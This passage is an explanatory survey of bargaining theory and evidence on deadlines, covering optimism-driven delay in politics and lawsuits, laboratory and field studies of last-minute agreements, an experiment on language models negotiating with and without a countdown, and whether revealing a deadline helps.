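The losing party can always threaten to wait for the next election. Just after a defeat this threat is weak, because four years of delay would destroy more than half of the deal's value. The threat gets stronger each year, so the winner has to give up more, although its legal powers do not change. In the last ten months before the election, both parties prefer to wait.

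Simsek and Yildiz give the example of the House Republicans, who were reluctant to negotiate over tax cuts in late 1999 after President Clinton had vetoed their first proposal. They hoped to win back the presidency, and after they did, they passed a large tax cut in 2001. More broadly, the political scientist David Mayhew found that between 1947 and 1990, Congress passed 25% fewer important laws in the two years before a presidential election than in the two years after one.

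The model also predicts more deadlock when the president cannot run again, since incumbents have an advantage and an open race is more likely to shift power. Simsek and Yildiz checked this for the 30 Congresses from 1953 to 2012. Congresses in the last two years of a president's second term passed 37% fewer important laws than those in the first two years of a first term. Congresses just before a first-term president's re-election race passed only 14% fewer than those in the two years after the race. These differences are in the predicted direction but not statistically significant.

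Parties may also delay because they would lose votes by compromising. Simsek and Yildiz point out that this motive applies only to issues that voters notice, whereas optimism could also delay an obscure judicial appointment. Counts of important laws cannot separate the two explanations, because voters are likely to notice most of those laws.

### News before a trial

In a lawsuit, the parties may be optimistic about the judge instead of about who will make the last offer. In *Pretrial negotiations under optimism*, Vasserman and Yildiz (2019) consider a plaintiff whose estimate of her chance of winning is higher than the defendant's. Here y is the gap between the two estimates. Decisive evidence, such as an internal company memo, may come to light at any time before the trial. The parties then settle at once if it favors the plaintiff, and she drops the case if it does not.

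Suppose the damages are $100,000, a trial would cost each side $15,000, and each month of talks costs each side $1,000. Decisive news arrives at a rate of 20% a month, and the two sides are equally likely to make each offer. News in the plaintiff's favor then leads to a settlement of $100,000. If she puts her chance of winning at 60% and the defendant puts it at 40%, y is 0.2.

Waiting another month gives the two sides a 20% chance of news, and their expectations of what it will bring differ by $20,000 (0.2 × $100,000). The apparent joint gain from waiting is 20% of that, or $4,000, and the cost is $2,000, so they wait. On the courthouse steps, they must choose between settling and going to trial. Their expectations of the verdict still differ by $20,000, but a trial would cost them $30,000 together, so they settle, for about $50,000 on average.

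With these figures, the parties settle on the first day if y is at most 0.10. If y is between 0.10 and 0.30, they wait for news and settle on the courthouse steps if none has come. Above 0.30, they go to trial unless news comes first.

Vasserman and Yildiz also find that the settlement date depends on which side is stronger. A plaintiff who makes most of the offers captures some of the costs that the defendant saves by settling early, so favorable news is worth more to her when the trial is far away. If she makes three of every four offers and y is 0.09, the parties wait to settle until about seven months before the trial, no matter how distant the trial was at the start. If the defendant is stronger and no news arrives, they settle immediately, just before the trial, or not at all.

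Most of England and Canada make the loser pay both sides' legal costs, which raises the stakes and so magnifies the effect of optimism. If all the costs in the example could shift to the loser and the trial were a year away, the parties could fail to settle on the courthouse steps with y as low as 0.19. But a plaintiff with little hope of winning might drop her case sooner. The parties also have a reason to wait if they will exchange most of their evidence late, so Vasserman and Yildiz recommend scheduling that exchange early.

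### Disagreement without secrets

When Ann sold her painting, delay was only possible, since a buyer with a high value accepted her first price. In Yildiz's deadline example, delay is certain, and both players know on the first day that they will not settle before the last round. Disclosure would not help, because each player already knows what the other believes and thinks the other is wrong.

The delay is also wasteful by the players' own estimates. Six rounds before the last, Ann and Bob would both expect to do better if they could sign a contract giving the whole surplus to whoever is drawn to make the next offer. Each would value this bet at 0.67, compared with 0.51 from waiting. The game doesn't allow such contracts, and without one, the loser of the draw would refuse to hand everything over. Litigants sometimes come close to such a bet with a high-low agreement, in which they go to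 trial but fix in advance how much the defendant will pay if he wins and if he loses.

Most economic theory rules out this kind of disagreement by assuming that people with the same information hold the same beliefs. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start from the same beliefs cannot disagree if each knows what the other now thinks, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Yildiz replies that negotiations often depend on one-off events, such as a particular mediator's behavior, with no track record that could bring opinions together.

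In practice, each side may not know how confident the other is. A player who seems more optimistic gets better terms in these models, so people would have a reason to feign confidence. That would bring back the contest of reputations in Abreu and Gul's model.

### How overconfident are negotiators?

Much of the direct evidence comes from people predicting how their own disputes will end. In a survey that Vasserman and Yildiz describe, American lawyers with at least ten years' experience gave themselves a 63% chance on average of reaching their minimum goal in a case set for trial, and 55% reached it. Less experienced lawyers did about the same. Confidence ranged from about 20% to 90%, but at most levels about half succeeded. If their confidence had come from knowing more about their cases, the more confident lawyers would have succeeded more often.

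In a 1983 experiment by Margaret Neale and Max Bazerman, participants in final-offer arbitration estimated, on average, a 68% chance that the arbitrator would choose their offer. At that average, the two sides' estimates add up to 136%, but their true chances must add up to 100%, so y, the excess, was 0.36. Linda Babcock and colleagues also found self-serving bias among union and school-board presidents in Pennsylvania. Negotiators seem to recognize this bias in other people but not in themselves, as the models assume.

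The largest estimate comes from Yasutora Watanabe, who fitted a model of this kind to malpractice cases in Florida from 1985 to 1999. He estimated that plaintiffs at first put their chance of winning at 96% and defendants put the plaintiffs' chance at 30%, when the true figure was about 50%. The model matches the data well, with a predicted average delay of 6.6 quarters against an actual 7.4. But the estimate is also the least direct, because Watanabe inferred these beliefs from when and how the cases ended and did not ask the parties. If something else caused part of the delay, the model may have attributed that part to optimism.

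How long the parties will wait for the last round depends heavily on the size of the bias. If lawyers on both sides overestimate their chances by 8 percentage points, as in the survey, y is about 0.16. In the example with δ = 0.95, Ann and Bob would then wait for the last round only if it were at most two rounds away, instead of six. Even 0.16 may be too high for disputes in general, because the survey covered cases already set for trial, and the most optimistic parties are the least likely to have settled by then.

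Evidence from arbitration fits the optimism explanation worst. Henry Farber and Bazerman argued in 1989 that optimism cannot explain why more disputes settle under final-offer arbitration than when the arbitrator is free to set any terms. James Andreoni and Madoff later found, in theory and in an experiment, that all-or-nothing judgments magnify optimism and make settlement less likely. The comparison is imperfect because parties to final-offer arbitration can moderate their offers. Still, it suggests that the cost and risk of failing to agree can affect settlement more than overconfidence does.

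## Evidence on when deals are struck

Bargainers may settle late because they want to make the last offer, are slowly lowering a price, hope to look stubborn or are overconfident. Any of these can produce a rush of deals before a deadline, so researchers cannot identify the cause from the rush alone. They learn more by changing one condition at a time, such as the length of the time limit, and seeing whether deals come later, fail more often or divide the money differently.

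### Dividing lottery tickets

Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker documented the pattern in the laboratory in *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (1988). Pairs of participants had a fixed time to divide 100 lottery tickets, each of which gave its owner a 1% chance of winning a personal prize. Pairs that did not agree in time got no tickets.

The tickets solve a problem that arises when people bargain over money. A person who dislikes risk may accept a poor deal to avoid the chance of getting nothing, and experimenters cannot easily observe how strongly each participant feels about this. With lottery tickets, only two final results are possible for each person. Write u(W) for the value of winning the prize and u(0) for the value of not winning it. Someone with a share q of the tickets then expects

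u(0) + q(u(W) − u(0)).

This rises linearly with q whatever the person's attitude to risk, so in theory cautious and bold participants face the same bargaining problem.

The method also let the experimenters vary the prizes and what each person knew about the other's prize. Such changes can greatly affect the terms of a deal, as in Roth and Malouf's 1979 experiment, where unequal prizes drew agreements towards two different ideas of a fair split. These changes had much less effect on timing, and agreements bunched near the end under very different conditions.

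Some of the pairs in the lottery experiments knew both prizes and still settled late, so the last-minute rush does not depend on one side hiding what a deal is worth to it. Ann's falling price for the painting, by contrast, made sense only because she did not know how much Bob valued it.

Other experiments impose a fixed schedule of offers, as Ståhl's game does. With δ = 0.9, the first proposer in that game should get 0.10 of the surplus if there are two rounds and 0.91 if there are three. Heggedal and McKay (2024), in *Discounting in finite-time bargaining experiments*, tried three ways of making delay costly in alternating-offers games. The number of rounds had no detectable effect under any of them, which is evidence against any account of timing in which people reason back carefully from the last round.

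Güth, Levati and Maciejovsky (2005), in *Deadline Effects in Sequential Bargaining*, varied the number of rounds, whether the money shrank over time and whether the two sides took turns proposing. Shrinking money and alternating roles both brought earlier deals, but only alternating roles significantly reduced the number of failed negotiations. A cost of waiting can thus lead people to settle earlier without making them much more likely to settle.

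Experimenters have also given pairs a fixed number of attempts to divide a known sum. Pairs with more attempts failed to agree more often because they conceded less. In one version, participants learned nothing about how earlier attempts had gone, and they failed about as often as pairs who could react to each other. At least in this setting, people could reach a deal without learning from refusals.

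### Less time and more failures

An experiment at Bilkent University in Turkey in 2014 and 2015 directly tested the effect of deadline length. Pairs of students played the heads of two departments who had to share a salary budget. The students first took a general knowledge quiz, and the experimenters told each pair who had scored higher. They also told them that the company used to pay the better performer 14,000 points and the other 7,000. A die roll set the new budget at either 15,000 or 27,000 points.

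This gave each side a respectable argument. The higher scorer could appeal to the old division of two thirds to one third, and the lower scorer could ask for an equal split. Either could send proposals and messages at any time, or accept the other's current proposal. They bargained only once, and got nothing from the negotiation if time ran out before they agreed.

Some pairs had 10 minutes to reach a deal and others had 90 seconds. A smaller group had only 45 seconds, and 8 of its 21 pairs failed to agree. The table compares the 10-minute and 90-second groups.

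| | 10 minutes | 90 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 89 | 70 |
| Pairs that failed to agree | 4.5% | 31.4% |
| Sum of the two first demands, as a share of the budget | 119% | 117% |
| Proposals per pair | 11.5 | 5.2 |
| Higher scorer's average share of a deal | 59% | 60% |
| Deals made in the last five seconds | 30.5% | 50% |

The shorter limit made failure about seven times as likely, but it hardly changed the average division. When failed talks are counted as zero, the higher scorers' average share of the budget fell from about 56% to 41%, and the lower scorers' fell from about 39% to 27%.

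The students in the 90-second group had time to bargain. They made a proposal about every 16 seconds, compared with about every 35 seconds in the 10-minute group. Both groups opened with much the same demands, and the students who reached a deal conceded about as much in total in either group. But the 90-second group had less time to close the gap between their demands, and many did not reach a deal.

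Inexperience may explain part of this, because people who bargain only once can misjudge how long they need. In a 2003 experiment by Matthias Sutter, Martin Kocher and Sabine Strauss, responders in an ultimatum game rejected about 60% of offers under time pressure and 20% without it. The difference disappeared when participants played repeatedly. Nobody has shown that experience would have the same effect in the more complex Bilkent game, but an experienced negotiator might well start conceding sooner.

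The shorter limit also seems to have made equal splits rarer among the pairs who agreed, possibly because the old pay ratio was easier to fall back on in a hurry. However, the drop in equal splits was only weakly significant in the simplest analysis, and deals at the two-thirds split did not become clearly more common.

### Why a review of earlier experiments found the opposite

In *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation*, Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne (1998) pooled earlier studies and concluded that high time pressure led negotiators to concede and cooperate more and made agreement more likely.

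Part of the conflict disappears once we distinguish how fast people concede from how much they concede in total. The 90-second pairs at Bilkent who reached a deal conceded about as much as the 10-minute pairs, in a fifth of the time on average, so time pressure made them concede much faster. More pairs still failed to reach a deal under the shorter deadline, because it reduced the time for talks by a larger factor than it sped up concessions.

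"Time pressure" also covers different things, and Stuhlmacher and colleagues combined several of them. When people lose something with each minute of delay, they have a reason to settle early. A deadline alone gives them no such reason, because a deal is worth as much in the last second as in the first. The Bilkent students could not leave early if they finished early, so the only downside of waiting was some risk of not reaching a deal.

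In the pooled studies, time pressure affected people's strategies more when the talks were simple and less when the opponent was inflexible. Its effect on cooperation was weaker when participants had incentives to perform well. The Bilkent students earned money according to their results, and the quiz and the old salaries gave each of them a reason to stand firm. The review's findings therefore suggest that time pressure would have less benefit in their negotiations.

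Damiano, Li and Suen (2011), in *Optimal deadlines for agreements*, offer a theoretical reason why both results can be right. In their model, costly delay can make negotiators more willing to share their private information. A deadline may cause stalling, in which the parties stop conceding for a while but resume at the end, or deadlock, in which they stop permanently. Extending the deadline hurts the parties in the first case, because it only prolongs the stall, and helps them in the second. An experiment on shorter limits could therefore find a benefit or a harm, depending on whether its participants would have stalled or deadlocked.

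### Language models without a clock

In most of these experiments, people know how much time they have left. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) varied this information and kept the rest of the negotiation the same. Their bargainers were large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

One model played a hiring manager and another a job candidate. They negotiated seven terms, including salary, holiday and location. Each had a private table assigning points to every possible term, and some trades benefited both. Each could leave the talks for an alternative worth 4,500 points.

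The talks lasted at most 240, 300 or 360 seconds. Each message used time at a rate of 150 words a minute, to imitate speech, so an average message of 93 words took 37 seconds. In one condition, the models received only the time limit, at the start. In the other, every message also came with the number of seconds left.

The main test, on 22 November 2025, used GPT-5.1-chat-latest, an OpenAI model that powered ChatGPT at the time. Pairs closed 12 of 300 deals (4%) without the countdown and 97 of 300 (32%) with it. The countdown helped most when the limit was longest, raising the share of deals closed from 11% to 56% with a 360-second limit but only from 0% to 8% at 240 seconds.

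The countdown hardly changed the offers. First offers were worth an average of 20,088 points to the two sides combined without the countdown and 20,046 with it. Last offers were worth about 19,500 in both conditions, more than twice the 9,000 the two sides would have got from their alternatives. But only 0.6% of messages led to a deal without the countdown, compared with 4.5% with it. After allowing for the time limit and the value of each offer to the side receiving it, Sehgal and colleagues found that the countdown multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 6.4.

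The model could negotiate well enough when the limit was a number of messages. Pairs limited to between five and nine messages reached agreement 98% to 100% of the time, and in the few failures, one side deliberately chose its alternative to a deal. Pairs with a time limit and no countdown exchanged 6.7 messages on average, which was enough to reach a deal, but they almost always failed to accept one before time ran out.

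This resembles the delay in Wittbrodt's model, where the responder does not know that an offer is the last. But the responder's refusal in that model is part of an equilibrium, whereas the language models lost deals that both sides preferred to their alternatives.

Missing information is only part of the explanation. These models evidently also have trouble acting on the time when they are told it. In another test, each message included a short reminder that the deadline was near and that the model should act urgently. The reminder didn't say how many seconds were left, yet pairs closed more deals than with the countdown.

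Follow-up tests in May 2026 support the same conclusion. When Sehgal and colleagues instructed GPT-5.1-chat-latest to estimate before each move how much time had passed, its closure rate rose from 1.7% to 35.7%, higher than its 23.7% with a countdown in the same batch of tests. The same instruction raised GPT-4.1's rate from 43.3% to 55.7%, still below its 70.3% with a countdown, and slightly lowered GPT-5-mini's, from 16.3% to 14.3%. Repeating the original time limit at every turn usually helped less than showing the time left.

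The countdown's effect also differed greatly between models in the original tests. Some of these models can reason at length before each message, and the table shows where the researchers varied this.

| Model | Deals with the limit only | Deals with a countdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 44.7% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 31.3% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.3% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 4.0% | 32.3% |
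| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three reasoning settings | 0.0% | 0.0% to 3.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 0.0% | 3.0% |

Only five of the ten differences were statistically significant. The low figures are hard to interpret, since a model that almost never reaches a deal may have trouble with the negotiation itself. Long reasoning also used up the available time, so GPT-5 could send only about 2.5 messages per negotiation. All the versions tested date from April to November 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to later models.

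The size of the effect also depends on the time limit. Without the simulated speaking time, the countdown raised GPT-5.1-chat-latest's closure rate from 1% to 84% with a 30-second limit. When the limit was two minutes or more, nearly every pair agreed with or without a countdown. In a second, harder negotiation, the model closed at most 5% of deals even with a countdown.

The experiment shows that changing what bargainers know about the time can greatly change how many deals they make, even if their offers stay the same. Bargainers may therefore rush to agree at a deadline because they are more willing to accept offers, and not only because the offers are better. The experiment had no human comparison group, so it does not establish that people would do better without a clock.

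### Labour contracts, trials and basketball

Field records cover bargaining over far larger stakes. In *Strikes and Holdouts in Wage Bargaining*, Cramton and Tracy (1992) examined 5,002 U.S. contract negotiations between 1970 and 1989, each involving at least 1,000 workers. They excluded new contracts that took effect before the old ones expired.

Only 12% of the negotiations ended before the expiry date. Of those still open, 15% ended on that date, and 24% of the remainder ended the next day. About 31% of all the negotiations ended on these two days. The other 57% turned into disputes. In 47% of all cases, the workers kept working under the old contract without a new agreement, which Cramton and Tracy call a holdout. Another 10% led to a strike, and 0.4% to a lockout, in which the employer keeps the workers out.

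The settlement rate fell sharply after the second day. Over the next six days, it fell from about 4% a day to about 2%. After the first week, roughly 11% of the remaining disputes ended each week. At that pace, half of the remaining disputes would end about every six weeks.

The two sides can still reach a deal after a contract expires, unlike after the last round of Ståhl's game, and production usually continues. But the union can now choose between striking and holding out. In half of the disputes that involved a strike, the strike began within two days of the expiry. A date can evidently cause deals to cluster by changing what happens without a deal, even if the parties can still agree later.

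Unions' choice between a strike and a holdout, in which workers keep working at their old wage, varied more with the economy than the total number of disputes did. Strikes became more common after a fall in unemployment or real wages. Cramton and Tracy explain this with a model in which only the firm knows how much it can pay, and a union strikes only if the old wage is low enough to justify the extra cost of a strike. Counting only strikes would miss most disputes and might make a change of threat look like a change in the parties' willingness to settle.

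Settlements of civil lawsuits are even more concentrated near the trial date. In a sample of Arizona cases that Gerald Williams described in 1983, 70% settled in the last 30 days before the trial and 13% on the day of the trial. Spier's model predicts such a rush. Another possible explanation is that lawyers with many cases do little work on each one until its trial is close, and may not know enough to settle it earlier.

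Some deadlines in professional basketball end a particular opportunity but leave the parties free to bargain again later. Teams in the National Basketball Association (NBA) can extend the contracts of certain young players only until a fixed hour before the season. In 2025, the deadline was 6 p.m. on the day before the first game (Marks and Bontemps, *Everything to know about upcoming NBA rookie contract extension decisions*, 2025). Players without an extension could still negotiate a new contract the following summer. Xin Nong and Weijing Huang study bargaining in the league in *Bargaining with a Deadline* (2026), which cites Ma and Manove's model of offers that take time to arrive.

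Players who reach the last day without a deal differ systematically from those who sign earlier. By the final week in 2025, the first three players chosen in the 2022 draft, in which teams take turns picking new players, had all signed extensions. Comparing early and late contracts would therefore partly mean comparing players teams had few doubts about with players who were harder to price.

### Who is still bargaining at the end

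In any record of negotiations, pairs who settle early drop out, so those still talking near the deadline differ from those who were talking at the start. If late offers succeed more often, the deadline may be the reason, but the offers may also be better, or the people receiving them may be different, which statisticians call a selection problem.

Acceptance rates alone don't show why buyers accept a later offer more often, as Ann's two-offer game from the painting example illustrates. With δ = 0.9, buyers accept her first price of 0.47 only 15% of the time, and those who refuse it accept her second price of 0.42 half of the time. Three things change between the rounds, and the model lets us separate them. A researcher who saw only the two rates might instead conclude that people become more agreeable as time passes, or that a small price cut is remarkably effective.

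| Price | Is it the last offer? | Who receives it | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | No | All buyers | 15% |
| 0.47 | Yes | All buyers | 53% |
| 0.47 | Yes | Buyers who refused the first offer | 45% |
| 0.42 | Yes | Buyers who refused the first offer | 50% |

Making the offer final adds 38 percentage points, because buyers can no longer wait for something better. Losing the keenest buyers subtracts 8 points, and the price cut adds 5. In this example, selection makes the effect of the deadline look smaller than it is.

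Combining easy and hard disputes in one sample can also create a trend where there is none. Suppose half of all disputes have a 20% chance of ending in any given week, the other half have a 5% chance, and these chances never change. In the first week, 12.5% of disputes end. After ten weeks most of the easy disputes are over, and the weekly rate has fallen to 7.3%. The parties would seem to be becoming less willing to settle, although no individual dispute has become harder to settle.

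Bargainers can also change their behavior while the overall rate of settlement stays steady, so the steady 11% of labour disputes that ended each week does not show that behavior within them was constant. Abreu and Gul's contest is an example. With r = 0.1, demands of 0.60 and 5% of bargainers committed, each side gives in at a constant rate of 0.2 per unit of time. After 10 units, 37% of those left are committed and will never give in. To keep the overall rate at 0.2, the flexible ones must by then be giving in at a rate of 0.32, up from 0.21 at the start.

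Experimenters can avoid much of this by assigning time limits at random. The pairs who get 90 seconds then resemble the pairs who get 10 minutes, so any difference in how often they fail to reach a deal is due to the limit. In the Bilkent experiment, everyone in a session had the same limit, so other differences between sessions could still affect the results, but nobody chose their own limit.

Even when time limits are assigned at random, looking only at successful talks introduces selection bias. Among the Bilkent pairs who agreed, 50% of those with 90 seconds did so in the last five seconds, compared with 30.5% of those with 10 minutes. But many more of the 90-second pairs failed to agree. Counting all pairs, 34.3% and 29.2% reached a deal in the last five seconds, and the difference is not statistically significant. The short limit clearly caused failures, but whether it also caused more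 last-second deals is much less certain.

The same caution applies to the scarcity of equal splits. If the pairs who ran out of time were often heading for an equal split, equal splits would be rarer among the completed deals even if the short limit had not changed anyone's idea of a good agreement.

### Observations that separate the explanations

Every explanation of late agreement predicts a rush at the end and earlier deals when waiting becomes costly enough, so neither the Arizona trials nor the effect of shrinking money favors one explanation over another. It is more useful to observe who controls the offers, what people can do instead of agreeing, and how certain they are about the deadline.

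In the reverse ultimatum game, where one side controlled the offers, proposers often stayed silent until the last few seconds, which fits the idea that people wait in order to have the last word. The Bilkent students also settled late, although either of them could make a proposal at any moment. In 77% of their agreements, the higher scorer got between 50% and 69% of the budget, the range between the two sides' average opening proposals. If well-timed ultimatums had decided these talks, some deals would probably have been very lopsided. The students may still have hoped to win with a last-minute offer, but few seem to have gained much from one.

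In Abreu and Gul's contest of reputations, one side eventually accepts the other's opening demand in full. The average Bilkent deal instead lay about halfway between the opening proposals. That average alone doesn't rule out the model, since it would also lie halfway if each side accepted the other's opening demand in half of the deals. But the students exchanged many proposals, which a bargainer trying to look immovable would have little reason to do.

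Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022) tested the reputation explanation more directly by giving some participants an outside option, which in theory removes the reason to look stubborn. Outside options reduced imitation of stubborn types and sped up agreement, but only when participants shared a belief about what counted as a stubborn demand. Participants also used the outside options too often, so the total gains were no larger. Heggedal and colleagues attribute this overuse to a concern for fairness. The result is good evidence that people sometimes delay to look stubborn, but it also shows that removing this motive need not make bargaining more efficient.

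*Wage Strikes in 1880s America* finds that each side was prepared to hold out longer when the strike cost it less or cost its opponent more. This supports the general idea of a strike as a contest of waiting in which neither side fully knows the other's position.

The strike evidence fits Abreu and Gul's version less well. In that model, if waiting becomes more expensive for Ann, Bob must give in faster once the contest is under way. He does better overall only because Ann is more likely to yield at the start. The strikes seem closer to a contest in which each side knows its own costs and must guess the other's.

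Evidence for optimism is harder to find in these experiments, because it requires knowing what people expected. The Bilkent experimenters asked each student what division a neutral arbitrator would consider fair. On average, higher scorers said that they should get 66% of the budget, and lower scorers said that the higher scorer should get 58%. In a lawsuit, such a gap could lead both sides to wait for a judge. These students had no arbitrator to wait for, and they earned nothing from the talks if they failed to agree. Their different ideas of fairness could make a deal harder to reach, but gave neither side a reason to prefer failure.

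Varying how well people know the deadline would help distinguish several of the explanations. Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler registered such an experiment, *Bargaining and Deadlines*, in December 2025. A buyer and a seller bargain over a price, and the experimenters vary both the uncertainty of the deadline and the cost of waiting.

Fanning's account of stubbornness implies that an uncertain deadline can make failure much more common. But someone who is waiting to make the last offer should make a serious offer sooner if the deadline is unknown, because there is no safe moment to wait for. In Simsek and Yildiz's model of lasting optimism, a sufficiently vague deadline also shortens the wait.

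## Hidden deadlines and the length of a deadline

In the models so far, both bargainers face the same deadline, even if they do not know exactly when it will fall. In practice, each side often has its own deadline, which the other cannot see. A buyer's loan offer may lapse on Friday, while the seller has until the end of the month to empty a warehouse.

Sandholm and Vulkan (1999), in *Bargaining with Deadlines*, studied automated agents that each know only their own deadline and can make or accept offers at any moment. In the only equilibrium outcome, both agents wait until the first deadline arrives, and the agent with that deadline then agrees to give the other everything.

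To see why the agents cannot simply split the surplus, suppose that Ann's and Bob's deadlines are each equally likely to fall at any time in the next ten days, and that waiting costs nothing. If both wait, the one with the later deadline wins the whole surplus. If Ann's deadline is nine days away, she has a 90% chance of winning, so she would refuse an equal split, as would anyone with more than five days left.

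If Bob is willing to take half, he must therefore have less than five days left. But then even if Ann has only four days left, she has an 80% chance of outlasting him, so she should refuse too. Only people with less than two and a half days left could still want an equal split, and repeating the argument rules them out too. The same argument works for any other split that gives both sides something.

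Anyone who makes a generous offer reveals that their deadline is early, so the other side should refuse and wait. If the other side accepts, the person who made the offer learns that they would have gotten a better deal by waiting.

Sandholm and Vulkan find that in most cases an agent's impatience and attitude to risk do not affect its payoff. One reason is that an agent who gives up everything gets zero whether it does so today or at the deadline, so even a very impatient agent gains nothing by giving up early. In Abreu and Gul's contest, people who give in keep part of the surplus, and they stop waiting because they want it sooner.

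The two also designed a protocol that produces the same outcome and gives each agent a strategy that is best whatever the other does. Under a simple rule of this kind, both agents would report their deadlines, and the one with the later deadline would receive everything when the earlier deadline arrived. An agent that claimed a later deadline than its real one could win more often, but every additional win would come after its real deadline, too late to be of use.

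Several assumptions make the result this extreme. A deal keeps its full value until an agent's deadline, then immediately becomes worthless to that agent. The agents have no alternative to a deal, so they will settle for zero, and they can close a deal instantly, so they risk nothing by waiting until the last moment. They also cannot prove when their deadlines are.

People would probably not behave this way. They often refuse very low offers, as in the ultimatum game, so a person with more time could rarely take everything. If the loser had to receive 0.20, an impatient person would have a reason to give in early, and impatience would matter again. If offers took time to arrive, as in Ma and Manove's model, someone who waited until the last second might miss the deal.

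### Why revealing a deadline can help

In Sandholm and Vulkan's model, the side with less time loses everything even when its deadline is secret. The model therefore doesn't support the common belief among negotiators that they should hide a final deadline, especially if they are in a weak position.

Suppose Ann could prove that she must stop on Friday. Bob would then know that Friday was his last chance too, even if he could have gone on for another month. He could no longer count on her to give in, because he would also get nothing if both held out. In the earlier example, where two people with a known deadline each demand 0.60 and decide at the final moment whether to give in, each expects 0.48.

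Moore (2004), in *Myopic prediction, self-destructive secrecy, and the unexpected benefits of revealing final deadlines*, found that negotiators expect to lose by revealing a final deadline but gain instead, because a partner who knows about the deadline concedes sooner. Negotiators think about the pressure on themselves and overlook that the deadline also ends the talks for the other side.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose Ann and Bob each open by demanding 0.80 and plan to lower their demands steadily to 0.20 by the time they expect the talks to end. Ann has to leave in an hour, but Bob thinks they have four hours, so she concedes four times as fast as he does. They reach a deal after 48 minutes, and she gets 0.32. If she tells him about her deadline, he concedes as fast as she does, and they agree on an equal split after half an hour.

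Keeping a deadline secret can also prevent a deal. Suppose Ann has a deadline of 60 minutes and neither she nor Bob plans to go below 0.40. They would need 72 minutes to reach agreement if Bob does not know about her deadline, but only 45 if he does.

The calculation assumes that Bob speeds up when he learns of the deadline. In the experiments that Stuhlmacher and colleagues pooled, time pressure affected negotiators' strategies more when the deadline was near, which gives this assumption some support. Disclosing the deadline may help less against someone who has decided not to concede.

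In *Effects of Revealing Final Deadlines on Negotiation Outcomes*, Francesca Gino and Moore tested whether the advice to reveal a deadline also holds for people in a weak position. They varied the time pressure on the negotiators, whether the other side knew about it, and how good each side's alternatives to a deal were. Negotiators did better when they revealed their deadlines, whether their alternatives were good or bad.

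This result needs an independent replication. Moore said in 2024 that Gino had run the study and collected and analyzed the data for their 2008 article, *Why Negotiators Should Reveal Their Deadlines*. Harvard University revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after concluding that she had committed research misconduct, which she denies, in four other papers.

Wittbrodt's model also provides a theoretical case for disclosure. The responder's bargaining power comes from not knowing which round is the last. He can refuse the proposer's preferred deal because, as far as he knows, a better offer may follow. When she makes that better offer, she reveals that the deadline has arrived. If she could prove earlier in the round that it was the last, he would do better to accept the deal she prefers.

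The advice to disclose applies only to deadlines that end the talks for both sides. Esade's *Tik tok tactics*, a business-school article that draws on Gino and Moore's work, distinguishes such deadlines from costs that build up over time. A hotel bill that only Ann pays gives Bob no reason to hurry. It makes her more impatient than he is, which lowers her share in Rubinstein's game, so she may be right to hide it.

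Disclosing her deadline could also hurt Ann if Bob controls the last offer. Once he knows exactly when she must leave, he can make an ultimatum just before then. If he suspects she invented the deadline, telling him may change nothing.

### A known date or a surprise ending

In Fuchs and Skrzypacz's model, the seller gets a good price because she knows when to make her final offer. If the talks can end without warning, she loses this advantage.

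Suppose Ann is selling her painting to Bob, and the talks may end at any moment, at a constant rate h. If they end without a sale, both get nothing. As in Rubinstein's game with a risk of breakdown, this risk acts like greater impatience, here raising the discount rate from r to r + h. But Ann never gets to make an offer that Bob knows is the last.

With a fixed deadline and rT = 0.1, Ann earned 0.226. If the talks instead end at random, after the same time on average, and she can revise her price very often, Coase's reasoning applies. In the equilibrium he had in mind, her price falls almost to zero at once, and Bob buys with little delay. A random deadline makes a deal earlier and more likely than a fixed one, and gives Bob nearly all of the surplus.

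If the end still comes at a random time but Ann gets enough warning to make one more offer, she can ask for too much until the warning comes and then ask for 0.50. This earns her 0.25/1.1, or 0.227, on average. The unpredictable date barely reduces her average earnings as long as she can still make the final offer.

In Fanning's contest of waiting, by contrast, an uncertain deadline made failure more common.

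The experiment registered as *Bargaining and Deadlines* should help show which effect is stronger. In its design, 384 participants bargain for 20 rounds with changing partners. The deadline is either exactly 90 seconds or equally likely to fall at any moment in the 2, 4, 8 or 16 seconds after that. In a similar earlier experiment in the same laboratory, about 25% of pairs who could have gained from a deal failed to make one, and the new experiment is large enough to detect a change of about 8 percentage points. If stubbornness causes most failures, even a two-second window could make them more common, and widening it to 16 seconds should have little further effect.

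### How long a deadline should be

Delay is pure waste when two people are only dividing a known sum, but it can be useful when each of them knows something that would improve a joint decision, because people who are bluffing gradually give up. Damiano and colleagues worked out how long a deadline should be in the second case.

In one of their examples, two firms must adopt a common technical standard. Each firm has developed a standard and knows only whether its own is good. At most one of the two is good. To use some illustrative numbers, adopting a good standard is worth $2 million to each firm, adopting a poor one is worth nothing, and the firm whose standard is adopted gains another $1 million. Each week of delay costs each firm $100,000, and neither can pay the other to agree. If they reach the deadline without a deal, a coin toss decides which standard they adopt.

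A firm with a good standard never gives in. A firm with a poor standard would rather adopt a good rival standard than keep its own, since $2 million is better than $1 million. But if the rival's standard is also poor, the firm prefers its own. The firm assigns probability γ to the rival's standard being poor. If the firms had to decide immediately, a firm with a poor standard would give in only if γ was below 50%.

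Suppose that γ starts at 60%. By holding out, a firm with a poor standard pays $100,000 a week for the chance that its rival also has a poor standard and gives in first, which would be worth $1 million. To keep both firms willing to wait, those with poor standards must give in at a rate x such that

γ·x·1,000,000 = 100,000, which gives x = 0.1/γ per week.

The longer a rival holds out, the more likely it is to have a good standard, so γ falls over time and concessions speed up. The concession rate rises from 0.17 a week to 0.20 a week after 2.2 weeks, when γ has fallen to 50%, whereas it stayed constant in Abreu and Gul's contest.

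Shortly before the deadline, concessions stop, because each firm would rather wait for the end than give in now. If γ is still above 50% at that point, the firms are deadlocked and leave the decision to the coin. If γ is below 50%, they are only stalling, and a firm with a poor standard gives in at the last moment. At exactly 50%, such a firm may either give in or leave the decision to the coin.

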